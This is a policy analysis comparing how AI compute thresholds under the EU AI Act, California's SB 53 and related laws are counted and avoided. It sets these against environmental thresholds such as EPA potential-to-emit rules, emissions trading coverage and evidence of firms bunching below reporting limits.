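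EPA has also changed how it interprets "common control". It used to look at contracts, shared staff and whether one business could operate without the other. Under its new interpretation, control means the power to dictate decisions that affect whether air-pollution rules apply or whether a plant complies with them. In 2018 EPA applied this interpretation to Meadowbrook Energy, which planned to process gas from a neighbouring landfill in Pennsylvania. It advised that the two were separate sources, even though Meadowbrook would depend on the landfill for its gas.

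The disputes changed which plants the 100-ton threshold covered, though the threshold itself stayed the same. EPA's narrower test of control is probably easier to apply, and it places duties on somebody who can carry them out. The older test was more useful for identifying when two businesses worked as one plant.

### What the EU counts towards a model's compute

The AI Act counts computation separately for each model. A company with ten separate models of 5 × 10^24 operations each has none above the EU's threshold of 10^25, just as REACH doesn't add up different substances. The Act requires a "cumulative" count for each model, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to include.

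| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including discarded data |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluating the model or testing its safeguards | No |
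| Experiments that help only through what staff learn from them | No |
| Training another model whose outputs this model learns from | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples of private text and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best ones. But it doesn't count failed experiments in generating data, even if they taught its researchers how to make the final data. This exclusion keeps the count manageable, since nobody could say how much of an earlier experiment ended up in a particular model. It also leaves out a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to work other than the final training runs of released models.

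The European Commission counts fewer kinds of computation toward the lower threshold of 10^23, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. For models without systemic risk, it includes only computation that directly updates the parameters, so generating synthetic data doesn't count. A provider therefore needs a separate total for each threshold.

Providers can estimate the total from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For a standard language model, they can instead estimate it from the numbers of parameters and tokens. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

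A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and all later work by the provider, or on its behalf, counts as work on the same model. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, releases it and then improves it with another 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so on the Commission's approach the provider must notify. The guidelines tell providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life, but a provider might dispute the need to notify because the Act's preamble refers only to computation before deployment.

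The provider is whoever puts the model on the market under its own name, even if a contractor trained it. REACH, by contrast, requires the contractor that physically produces a substance to register it. For a model built by a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but the Commission decides case by case.

### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

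Suppose company A trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and company B, which has no connection with A, trains it further with 8 × 10^24. B has used about 27% of A's total, which is less than a third (10^25 operations), so under the indicator it doesn't become a provider. A remains responsible for the original model, and B has no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model, although its version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations in total.

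| Situation | Line for the modifier | Result for 8 × 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| A used 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | B is not a provider |
| A used 2 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | B is a provider |
| A's model has systemic risk, but B can't find out or estimate its compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | B is a provider |
| A does the extra training itself | None | Same model; A's duties continue |

The third row comes from a fallback rule. If B can't be expected to know A's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace A's total with the legal threshold of 10^25. B then becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and takes on all the duties of one, so B's duties can depend on whether A has disclosed its compute.

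This situation could be common. According to the European Commission's summary of the documentation duties, the file that providers keep for the authorities must include how much computation they used. The documents they must give to companies building on the model cover its architecture, parameters and data, but the summary doesn't list compute among their contents. A simple remedy would be to require providers to give these companies the compute figure too.

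Even a disclosed figure may be too imprecise to show whether B's compute exceeds a third of A's. If A reports 3 × 10^25 and the figure is accurate to within 30%, the true total is between 2.1 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25. A third of that is between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, and B's 8 × 10^24 falls within that range.

The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger. If a modification leaves the number of parameters unchanged, using a third of the original compute means training on a third as many tokens. One small model in the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on more than 12 trillion tokens to become its provider.

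The rule treats small and large models equally, as the Commission wanted, but it also lets a modifier use more compute before becoming a provider if the original model used more. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, roughly what David Sacks says leading models now use, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^26. That is 33 times the amount at which a developer of a new model takes on the EU's heaviest duties. Lawmakers could add a fixed ceiling, so that a modifier becomes a provider at a third of the original compute or at a fixed number of operations, whichever is lower.

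The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold, and it described the rule as mainly forward-looking. In practice, the rule therefore exempts most firms. If the original model has no systemic risk, firms above the threshold only have to document their own changes and data.

### Small changes with large effects

Practitioners' main complaint is that a company can change a model substantially without using much compute. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) points out that compute is only an indicator, so a modification that uses little compute could still make a company a provider if it significantly changed the model's risks. A company that stays below a third of the original model's training compute therefore can't be completely sure that it isn't a provider.

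Many commercial uses are easier to classify. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells chatbots based on GPT-4. The company writes its own instructions for the model and connects it to customers' documents, but doesn't retrain it. The company concluded that it was not a provider of a general-purpose model. Similarly, a paint maker that buys registered substances and mixes them doesn't have to register anything under REACH, because mixing creates no new substance.

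If the paint maker's ingredients reacted to form a new substance, the company would become a manufacturer, and a chemist could identify the substance. AI has no comparable test for when a modified model becomes a new one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective and meaningful dividing line.

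Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed, either by comparing its abilities before and after modification or by comparing its answers to individual questions. Regulators could also use proxies that are easier to measure, such as compute or the amount of data, once experiments had shown how well these predict changes in behaviour. The researchers leave the level of any threshold to policymakers, and doubt that developers will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. Without experiments linking compute to changes in behaviour, the Commission's choice of a third is only a reasonable guess about which modifications matter.

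### Fine-tuning and affiliates in American law

California's SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. The law has no one-third rule, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. On that wording, a company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer. New York and Illinois take much the same approach.

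Under SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. A fixed threshold like this avoids having to find out how much compute the original developer used. But it is harder to reach with a small model than with a large one, which is the unequal treatment the Commission wanted to avoid.

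SB 53 explicitly counts affiliates for revenue but not for compute. A developer is a "large developer", and has to publish a safety framework, if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A laboratory with no sales is a large developer if its parent company earned more than $500 million, and three sister companies with $200 million each would exceed the limit together. REACH treats the three importers in the opposite way. The compute test refers to a single person's use of computing power and doesn't explicitly add the operations of affiliates that share the work on one model.

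### Problems for rule-writers

Some of the hardest cases involve several companies. Suppose B passes its version of A's model to company C, which adds another 8 × 10^24 operations. Together, B and C have used 1.6 × 10^25, more than half of A's compute, but each has used less than a third. The guidelines don't specify whether C should compare its work with A's 3 × 10^25 or with the 3.8 × 10^25 that A and B used together, or whether B's contribution counts at all. California's wording has a similar problem if one company uses 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model may exceed the threshold, but neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer.

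A running total would solve part of this problem. Each company would add its own compute to a record passed on with the model, and the company that pushed the total over the threshold would become the provider. However, that company might have contributed only 1% of the compute, and it would have to assess changes that others had made. Rule-writers could require a minimum contribution before the duties apply, or share the duties among everyone who made a substantial change.

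American air law offers a partial precedent, because plants also expand in stages. Under a policy EPA issued in 2009 and confirmed in 2018, separate projects at a plant count together if they are substantially related, technically or economically. EPA presumes that projects three or more years apart are unrelated. But the policy covers only projects at one plant, and successive versions of an AI model may come from unconnected companies.

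Models trained on another model's outputs, a method called distillation, are harder still. Suppose a developer has a 500-billion-parameter model, which took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, write a trillion tokens of private training text. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the text takes about 10^24 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 1.8 × 10^23. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's total is about 1.2 × 10^24, which includes the operations used to write the text but not those used to train the larger model. If the larger model's training also counted, the total would be about 3.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold.

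Neither total is a good guide to the smaller model's abilities. The first leaves out most of the compute behind the text it learned from, while under the second, every small model counts as equal to its teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the amendments of March 2026, instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

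Another approach could follow REACH's rules on intermediates, which are substances that firms use up in making other substances. In an example from ECHA, a company makes 2,300 tonnes of a substance and uses 1,700 of them as an intermediate under strict controls. It reports both figures, but only the other 600 tonnes determine how much safety data it needs. A compute law could likewise require developers to report which models a new model learned from, and how much compute those models took, without adding that compute to the new model's total. Officials could use these reports when deciding whether to test a small model.

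It can also be unclear who is modifying a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model online while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them counts as the modifier. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has since published answers on how duties may shift depending on how much the model is modified and who has operational control of the result. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the guidelines never clearly define what an AI model is, which leaves it uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all.

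For hosted models, lawmakers could place more of the duty on the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists options such as requiring developers to block fine-tuning above a set amount of compute. That could work well while the developer controls access to the model, but a developer that has published its weights can't stop others from fine-tuning them.

EPA's 2018 test of control would fit hosted fine-tuning quite well, because it depends on who can make the decisions that determine compliance. It could also help with affiliates. The AI Act treats work "on behalf of" a provider as the provider's own, but the guidelines don't address whether a sister company that improves a model for its own customers is acting on the provider's behalf. A rule that added together the compute of companies under common control would settle most of these cases, but its drafters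 would have to define control more precisely than EPA did in 1980.

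## Installed capacity or actual output

Lawmakers can base a threshold on capacity, the most a plant's boilers could burn, or on output, the pollution they actually release in a year. The EU's emissions trading system uses capacity to decide which combustion plants it covers, while California and China use yearly emissions. American air permits mix the two. AI regulators have a similar choice between measuring how fast a company's computers are and measuring how many operations a training run took.

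### One boiler at three levels of use

A gas boiler rated at just over 20 megawatts of thermal input burns about 20 megawatt-hours of gas an hour at full power. Each megawatt-hour releases roughly 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the boiler emits about 4 tonnes an hour.

| Hours at full power in a year | Carbon dioxide | EU threshold (more than 20 megawatts) | Threshold of 25,000 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
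| 8,760 (all year) | About 35,000 tonnes | Above | Above |
| 4,000 | About 16,000 tonnes | Above | Below |
| 500 | About 2,000 tonnes | Above | Below |

The boiler would have to run for about 6,200 hours, or 71% of the year, to emit 25,000 tonnes. Under the EU's rule, its running hours don't affect whether it enters the system.

### The EU's rules for adding units and leaving out small emitters

To find an installation's capacity, the operator adds up the thermal input of everything on the site that burns fuel, including boilers, furnaces, turbines, dryers and engines. Units below 3 megawatts don't count. A factory with a 12-megawatt boiler, a 7-megawatt furnace and two 2.5-megawatt dryers has 24 megawatts installed, but only 19 count, so it stays outside the system. If it replaces the furnace with a 9-megawatt one, the total that counts rises to 21 megawatts and the factory enters the system.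 It then needs allowances for the dryers' emissions as well, because the 3-megawatt rule applies only when deciding whether a site enters.

Actual emissions help determine whether a small emitter can leave the European Union's emissions trading system. *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), which created the system, lets a national government exclude an installation that emitted less than 2,500 tonnes in each of the previous three years. Simplified monitoring continues, and the installation must return if it emits 2,500 tonnes or more in any one year. The government can also exclude backup units that ran for no more than 300 hours a year. A separate provision lets it exclude installations that emit less than 25,000 tonnes and have less than 35 megawatts of combustion capacity, but only if the government applies an equivalent measure, such as a carbon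 tax.

The boiler that runs for 500 hours qualifies for the first exclusion, and would still qualify at up to about 620 hours. But governments don't have to offer any of these exclusions, so one country may exempt a boiler that another would keep in the system.

In July 2026 the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the system. It considered lowering the 20-megawatt threshold to include more small installations, but decided this would be disproportionate. A second trading system, which puts the duty on fuel suppliers, will cover most of those installations' emissions. Regulating suppliers avoids the choice between capacity and output for small boilers, because suppliers pay for the emissions from the fuel they sell.

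### Thresholds based on yearly emissions

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) includes most industrial facilities and power plants in its emissions trading system once they emit 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in a year. A facility that crosses the threshold generally stays covered until its emissions have been lower for a whole compliance period, usually three years. This stops a plant near the threshold from moving in and out of the system every year. CARB also doesn't count what an uncovered power plant emits while running under a state of emergency for a severe energy shortage, so helping during the shortage doesn't force the plant to buy allowances.

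California's cap-and-invest programme covers about 350 facilities and roughly 80% of the state's emissions, according to the California Legislature. CARB's *Submission of Proposed Cap-and-Invest Regulation Amendments* (2026) records that the board approved amendments in May. The amended text keeps the 25,000-tonne threshold.

China's national threshold is 26,000 tonnes of emissions in the previous year, according to *China National ETS*, a profile from the International Carbon Action Partnership, a forum of governments with carbon markets. A company emits roughly that much by burning 10,000 tonnes of standard coal. Until 2023, China also considered emissions from earlier years. For 2019 and 2020, it covered any power company that had reached 26,000 tonnes in any year since 2013, even if the company had since cut its emissions.

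China's national carbon market covered 3,378 companies in 2025. Caixin's *China to Add Petrochemicals, Chemicals to National Carbon Market* (2026) reports that the government will add the petrochemical and chemical industries, after which the market would cover about 80% of the country's carbon dioxide emissions.

Hubei province's carbon market used to base its threshold on energy use. ICAP's *Compare ETS* records that Hubei first covered companies using more than 60,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, then lowered the threshold to 10,000 tonnes, and in 2023 switched to a threshold of 13,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. An emissions threshold is closer to what the law is meant to control, because a factory that replaces coal with gas can use the same amount of energy while emitting little more than half as much carbon dioxide.

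### Potential to emit

Regulators calculate a plant's potential to emit under the US Clean Air Act by assuming that it runs full-time, and they reduce the figure only for enforceable limits, such as a permit condition on hours or fuel. A manager's plan to run the plant for only 500 hours doesn't count. A plant that accepts an enforceable limit to stay below the major-source threshold is called a synthetic minor source. EPA once recognised only limits that the federal government could enforce, but courts rejected that position in 1995 and 1996, and EPA has since accepted limits that a state can enforce in practice.

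It is unrealistic to assume that an emergency generator runs full-time. A diesel generator that emits 30 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour would emit 131 tons if it ran all year, enough on its own to make the site a major source under the usual 100-ton threshold. In 1995 EPA therefore advised regulators to assume 500 hours a year for generators that run only when the grid fails, which lowers the figure to 7.5 tons. A data centre with 14 such generators would still exceed 100 tons, although in most years they would hardly run except for tests.

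Counting potential to emit can also make a low threshold cover many more sources. When EPA began regulating greenhouse gases, it calculated that applying the 100-ton threshold to them would raise the number of sources needing operating permits from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. Most of the additional sources would have been homes and commercial buildings, whose furnaces run far less than full time. EPA tried to raise the threshold for these gases, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA could not require a plant to get a permit because of its greenhouse gases alone.

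### Advantages of each approach

A capacity threshold is the most predictable kind for a factory owner, who knows a boiler's rating before ordering it. That rating changes only when somebody changes the equipment. With an output threshold, a cold winter or a large order can make a factory exceed it as late as December. Potential to emit is also predictable, provided that the owner negotiates any limit before building.

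Capacity is also easy to check, since an inspector can read the rating plate on a boiler. To apply an output threshold, officials need data from companies below it as well as above it. California requires many facilities to report their emissions once they reach 10,000 tonnes, and China had petrochemical and chemical companies measuring their emissions from 2015, about a decade before it decided to include them in its emissions trading system. Chinese companies in the system report every month, and provincial authorities check the figures. Fines for false reports start at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A trading system needs some of this work for covered plants anyway, because the regulator has to know their emissions to collect the right number of allowances. An output threshold adds relatively more work where companies that cross it only have to file a form.

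Capacity thresholds work poorly for backup plants, which rarely run. The EU's exclusions and EPA's 500-hour assumption correct for this, but they reintroduce some monitoring of actual use.

The approaches also reward different behaviour. A company just above an output threshold can leave the system by burning less fuel, but one just above a capacity threshold has to remove equipment. Burning less would only reduce the number of allowances it needs. The EU found that its capacity rule could penalise clean investment. A factory that replaced a gas boiler with an electric one might fall below 20 megawatts and lose the free allowances that had made the investment worthwhile. The directive, as consolidated in March 2024 (European Union, 2024), lets such a factory stay in until the end of the current five-year period or the next one.

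### Clusters and training runs

President Biden's executive order set both kinds of threshold. The output threshold was 10^26 operations for a training run. The capacity threshold applied to any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, where a cluster meant a group of machines in one data centre with fast connections between them. The owner had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

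The two are related in the same way as the boiler's rating and its yearly emissions:

days to reach the training threshold = training threshold ÷ (cluster speed × share of that speed achieved × 86,400)

If a cluster at the order's threshold achieves 40% of its theoretical speed, a realistic figure for a large training run, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in under three days, but would need more than nine months to reach the 10^27 that David Sacks says leading models now take.

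Unlike a boiler, a chip has more than one rating, because it works faster on less precise numbers. In September 2024 the AI company xAI started up a cluster in Memphis with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Their combined speed is about 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, just under the threshold, and almost twice that with 8-bit numbers. The order didn't specify which precision to use. About 44,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips reach the threshold at 16 bits, and about 11,000 at 4 bits.

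The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs and clusters planned for the next six months, and the department expected the rules to affect no more than 15 companies. It had not finalised the rules when President Trump revoked the order. The EU's AI Act and the three state laws have no threshold for clusters.

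| Stage | What a cluster threshold reveals | What a training threshold reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Who has a large enough machine, where it is and how fast it is | What the developer says it intends to train, if the law covers plans |
| During training | Nothing new, unless the owner also reports how it uses the machine | When the running total crosses the threshold |
| After training | The most computation the machine could have performed | The total for a particular model, which officials can then test |

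A cluster threshold is most useful before training, when a threshold on training compute depends on the developer reporting its plans honestly. A company can hide those plans much more easily than a building full of chips and the power lines that feed it. After training, officials can use the cluster's speed to help check what the developer tells them. A cluster that runs at 10^20 operations per second, used at 40%, can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, so a developer with no other computers could not have trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations in that time.

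But a company that owns a cluster may not use it for training. Heim and Koessler point out that the same hardware can also run models for customers. According to the George Washington article, answering users of a popular model can eventually take several orders of magnitude more computation than training it did. A cluster threshold may therefore cover many machines that never train a large model. These machines resemble the backup boiler in this respect, but they can do more harm. According to the same article, more computing power for running models would let an attacker run many copies at once, for instance in a cyberattack.

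The order's cluster threshold could also miss large training runs. A cluster at a fifth of the threshold, 2 × 10^19 operations per second, reaches 10^26 operations in about 145 days without being reportable. Two larger clusters at different sites, each still below the threshold, could also share one training run without being reportable, because the order counted each data centre separately.

### Registering data-centre capacity

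Governments have started to register data centres, mostly for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. Since 2024 the EU has required operators to report yearly on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. The Clean Cloud Act, a US Senate bill of April 2025, would have the EPA collect electricity data from data centres above 100 kilowatts. A British cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 sets thresholds of 1 megawatt for data centres that serve other companies and 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner.

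These levels are very low for AI training. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, then 500 kilowatts supports about 360 chips, which would take about 22 years to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster at the order's threshold would need around 140 megawatts. Registers like these would therefore include almost every site that matters to an AI regulator, along with many ordinary data centres. They could give officials each site's address and rough size. To estimate computing speed, officials would also need to know which chips each site uses, because newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity.

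Electricity records would show how heavily the owner uses the machines, which the order's cluster threshold did not measure. A site that draws 140 megawatts around the clock is clearly busy, but its electricity bill won't show whether it is training a model or answering questions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement that would regulate training directly, banning runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. Countries would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40% of its rated speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24, so nobody could quickly carry out a banned training run on an unregistered cluster.

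The agreement is far stricter than anything legislators are considering, but they could borrow its method of working backwards from the training threshold. Suppose a state with a threshold of 10^26 operations wanted to know about every cluster that could reach it within a year. At 40% utilization, the cluster threshold would be about 8 × 10^18 operations per second, a twelfth of the level in Biden's order. That is about 8,000 H100s, or 11 megawatts. The reporting duty would have to be light, since many of these clusters would only be serving customers.

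For heavier duties, regulators could adapt the potential-to-emit rule and assume that a large cluster will train a model above the threshold unless its owner accepts an enforceable limit on its use. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a version of this for companies that rent out computing power. It would have required operators of clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, whatever the customer planned to do with it.

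A limit on use is harder to verify for a cluster than for a boiler, where a meter records the hours it runs. A promise to run models but not train them would be especially hard to check, because reinforcement learning consists largely of a model generating answers, which looks much like serving customers. A cap on each customer's annual computing use would be easier to enforce, since cloud companies already record this for billing. Such a cap would not help with a developer that owns its cluster, so officials would need access to that developer's usage logs.

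## Staying just below the line

A company that knows where a threshold lies can plan around it. If the duties above it are expensive, more companies than expected end up slightly below it, a pattern economists call bunching. Bunching is good evidence that companies respond to a threshold, but it doesn't show how they got below it or whether the public is safer as a result.

### How economists measure bunching

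In an invented example, a state imposes heavier duties on plants whose permits allow 100 tons or more of a pollutant a year. A researcher counts the plants in each 10-ton band, sets aside the bands near the threshold, and fits a line or curve to the rest. Extending it across the omitted bands predicts how many plants they would contain without the threshold.

| Permitted tons a year | Plants predicted | Plants found | Difference |
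|---|---|---|---|
| 80–90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 90–100 | 80 | 125 | +45 |
| 100–110 | 70 | 35 | −35 |
| 110–120 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| 120–130 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The 45 extra plants below the threshold match the 45 missing ones above it, so about 45 plants seem to have kept their permits below 100 tons to avoid the duties. But this estimate depends on how accurate the predicted curve is. If the curve had predicted 100 plants between 90 and 100 tons, the excess would be 25. Researchers therefore look for a second comparison, such as data from before the law took effect.

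Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) distinguishes notches from kinks. At a notch, crossing the threshold changes a firm's total costs at once. At a kink, only the cost of each further unit changes, as when a higher tax rate applies only to income above a limit. According to *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2020), researchers can use bunching at a notch to infer how strongly people or firms respond to an incentive, but they need further assumptions to do this at a kink. Chemical and environmental thresholds are mostly notches, because one more pound can trigger a set of duties.

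Even at a notch, very different behaviour can produce the same data. Suppose a factory processes 27,000 pounds of toluene a year, so it has to report to the Toxics Release Inventory, whose threshold is 25,000 pounds. It could replace 3,000 pounds with a water-based cleaner. It could move 3,000 pounds' worth of work to a second site across town. It could misreport by choosing an estimate that comes out at 24,500 pounds. Or it could fail to send the form. In all four cases the factory stops reporting, but only the first reduces anyone's exposure.

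### Evidence from registers, permits and carbon markets

When a facility drops below the reporting threshold, its remaining releases disappear from the public register, so the register shows a larger fall than actually happened. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, measured this effect in Massachusetts. The state suits such a study because its own toxics law makes factories report how much of each chemical they use, which shows how close a factory was to the threshold before its reports stopped. Up to 40% of the reported decline in toxic releases may have come from facilities that no longer had to report.

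If reported releases fell from 10 million pounds to 6 million, for example, as much as 1.6 million pounds of the fall could be an artefact of the threshold. A factory that really cuts its use of a chemical from 26,000 pounds to 24,000 adds to that figure, because its releases then disappear from the register, so the figure doesn't measure cheating. Bennear also found that ranking facilities by their reported releases could put them in the wrong quarter of the list up to 45% of the time, which is a serious problem for a register meant to let people compare their local factory with others.

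Air permits are better suited to measuring bunching because they give figures for plants on both sides of the threshold. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) uses permit data on 46,348 facilities in nine American states, with nearly half of the data from Illinois. It compares each plant's potential to emit with the major-source threshold, which is usually 100 tons a year but 25 or 10 in some places with very dirty air. This variation helps distinguish a response to the threshold from a preference for round numbers, which would produce a cluster near 100 tons everywhere.

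One study found that many plants keep their potential to emit just below 100 tons, the threshold for a major source. In its statistical model, the smallest plant that chooses to be a major source has a potential to emit of about 124 tons, so plants that would otherwise fall between 100 and 124 tons mostly stay below 100. Major sources face stricter technology standards, more frequent permit renewals and more enforcement, which rises by about half a standard deviation at the threshold.

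However, plants near the threshold emit only about a fifth of what their permits allow. Some gap is normal, because potential to emit assumes that a plant runs at full capacity all year. But the gap means that a plant can often accept a lower limit without cutting its emissions. For example, a plant with a potential of 120 tons that emits 24 can agree to stay below 100 and operate as before. The results are preliminary, and Ozaltun and colleagues have yet to publish their estimates of how other rules would affect pollution and output.

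The evidence from California's carbon market is weaker. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou 2024) compared emissions in 2011, before the market started, with those in 2013, and found that a cluster of firms had appeared just below the 25,000-tonne threshold. A test for a sudden drop in the number of firms at the threshold was statistically significant in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021, but in none of the years before the market started.

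When Oumarou looked only at firms already in the data in 2011, the 2013 cluster disappeared. Oumarou attributes this to new firms being able to choose cleaner equipment when they build, while existing ones would have to replace theirs. This is plausible, but California also extended emissions reporting to many plants between 10,000 and 25,000 tonnes at around the same time. Some of the "new" firms may therefore be old plants that hadn't had to report before, which would produce much the same pattern even if no firm was avoiding the threshold.

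About 40% of the firms were below the threshold, but they produced only 1.12% of the emissions. In Oumarou's economic model, ending the exemption would raise productivity by 0.2%, mainly because fairly productive firms would no longer limit their output to stay exempt.

Outsiders can't easily run the same test on REACH, because ECHA publishes a substance's tonnage band rather than each company's exact tonnage. ECHA could run it, since companies must tell it how much they make or import.

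### Synthetic minor permits

Synthetic minor sources are plants that accept enforceable limits on their emissions to avoid major-source status. The threshold for that status depends on the permit and the pollutant. In 2019 the United States had 27,498 synthetic minor sources and 12,282 major sources, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting to Assure Permits Adhere* (2021).

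| Permit | Major-source level, tons a year |
|---|---|
| Operating permit, common pollutants | 100, or less where the air is dirty |
| Operating permit, hazardous air pollutants | 10 of any one, or 25 of all combined |
| Construction permit where the air meets national standards | 250, or 100 in 28 listed industries |
| Construction permit where it doesn't | 100, or less where pollution is worse |

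Hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, can cause cancer or other serious illness, so their thresholds are much lower.

A plant can accept a limit on its emissions, its production, or how it operates, such as its hours, fuel or required pollution controls. In one permit that the inspectors describe, a natural gas site could release 1,127 tons of organic vapours a year, so its owner installed a device to burn them. If the device destroys 95% of the vapours, 56 tons remain and the site is a minor source, but at 91%, about 101 tons remain and it should be a major source. The site's classification therefore depends on how well the device works, and in a 2014 EPA study, one of eight sites had a device that achieved only 60%.

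Under EPA's guidance, the limit therefore has to be technically accurate, with evidence for assumptions like the 95%. It has to cover a period short enough for an inspector to check, ideally hours, days or a month, and at most a year. An annual limit should also apply to every run of 12 consecutive months, so that the regulator can check it each month. Finally, the permit has to specify how the plant will show that it complies, including what it will measure and record. A permit that only requires the plant to emit less than 249 tons doesn't meet these requirements. In 1988 a federal court held that such blanket limits aren't enforceable in practice.

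The inspectors checked 30 permits for 16 natural gas sites in Colorado and Oklahoma and found that 23 fell short of the guidance.

| Problem | Limits affected |
|---|---|
| Too little documentation to check that the limit is accurate | 96 of 523 |
| Too little monitoring of pollution controls | 55 of 523 |
| Unsuitable time period | 25 of 523 |
| No method for checking compliance | 26 of 230 in Oklahoma |

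These failings don't prove that the sites were polluting too much, and Colorado's regulators said that the combustion devices reach 95% most of the time. A sample of 16 sites in one industry also doesn't show how common the problem is nationally. But both states had inspected all 16 sites on schedule, and more frequent visits wouldn't have fixed the problem, because an inspector can't enforce a limit that the permit gives no way to measure. EPA didn't routinely review synthetic minor permits, and staff in one regional office said that minor sources weren't their responsibility.

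Small faults matter most at plants close to the threshold. The inspectors worked through the example of a site that had four combustion devices and a permit for about 95 tons. If one device ran at 60% for six days, the site would reach 100.01 tons for the year, and perhaps nobody would notice without good monitoring.

A plant can appear to be below a threshold while its real emissions are above it, even if nobody lies. In 2018 the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, examined 21 American wood-pellet plants, most of which had accepted blanket limits just below the 250-ton threshold. It found that seven had broken their limits and four more had permits that didn't require the pollution controls they needed, as the EPA Office of Inspector General recounts. The industry was young, and both companies and states had underestimated how much vapour its equipment gives off.

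EPA expects states to inspect plants at 80% to 100% of the major-source level at least once every five years. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight* (2024) found that regulators in Texas and the Los Angeles area weren't identifying these plants. It found 18 likely cases in Texas and 109 in California. Over six years, the regulators had not visited 11 of the Texas plants or 27 of the California plants. Texas replied, correctly, that no law or regulation required it to track them, because EPA had set out its expectations only in guidance.

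### "Once in, always in"

If a plant can stay below a threshold by accepting a limit, lawmakers must also decide whether a plant already above it can get out of the stricter rules the same way. EPA has changed its answer several times for hazardous air pollutants. Major sources of these pollutants must meet strict standards that EPA bases on the best-performing plants in each industry, while smaller "area sources" face lighter rules or none.

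| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 1995 | EPA adopts "once in, always in": a plant that is a major source when a standard first takes effect must follow it permanently |
| January 2018 | EPA withdraws the policy and lets plants reclassify at any time |
| November 2020 | EPA puts the 2018 position into a formal rule |
| 2024 | EPA restores permanent coverage for major sources of seven pollutants |
| June 2025 | Congress cancels the 2024 rule |
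| January 2026 | EPA publishes a rule that removes the 2024 text and reinstates the 2020 rule |

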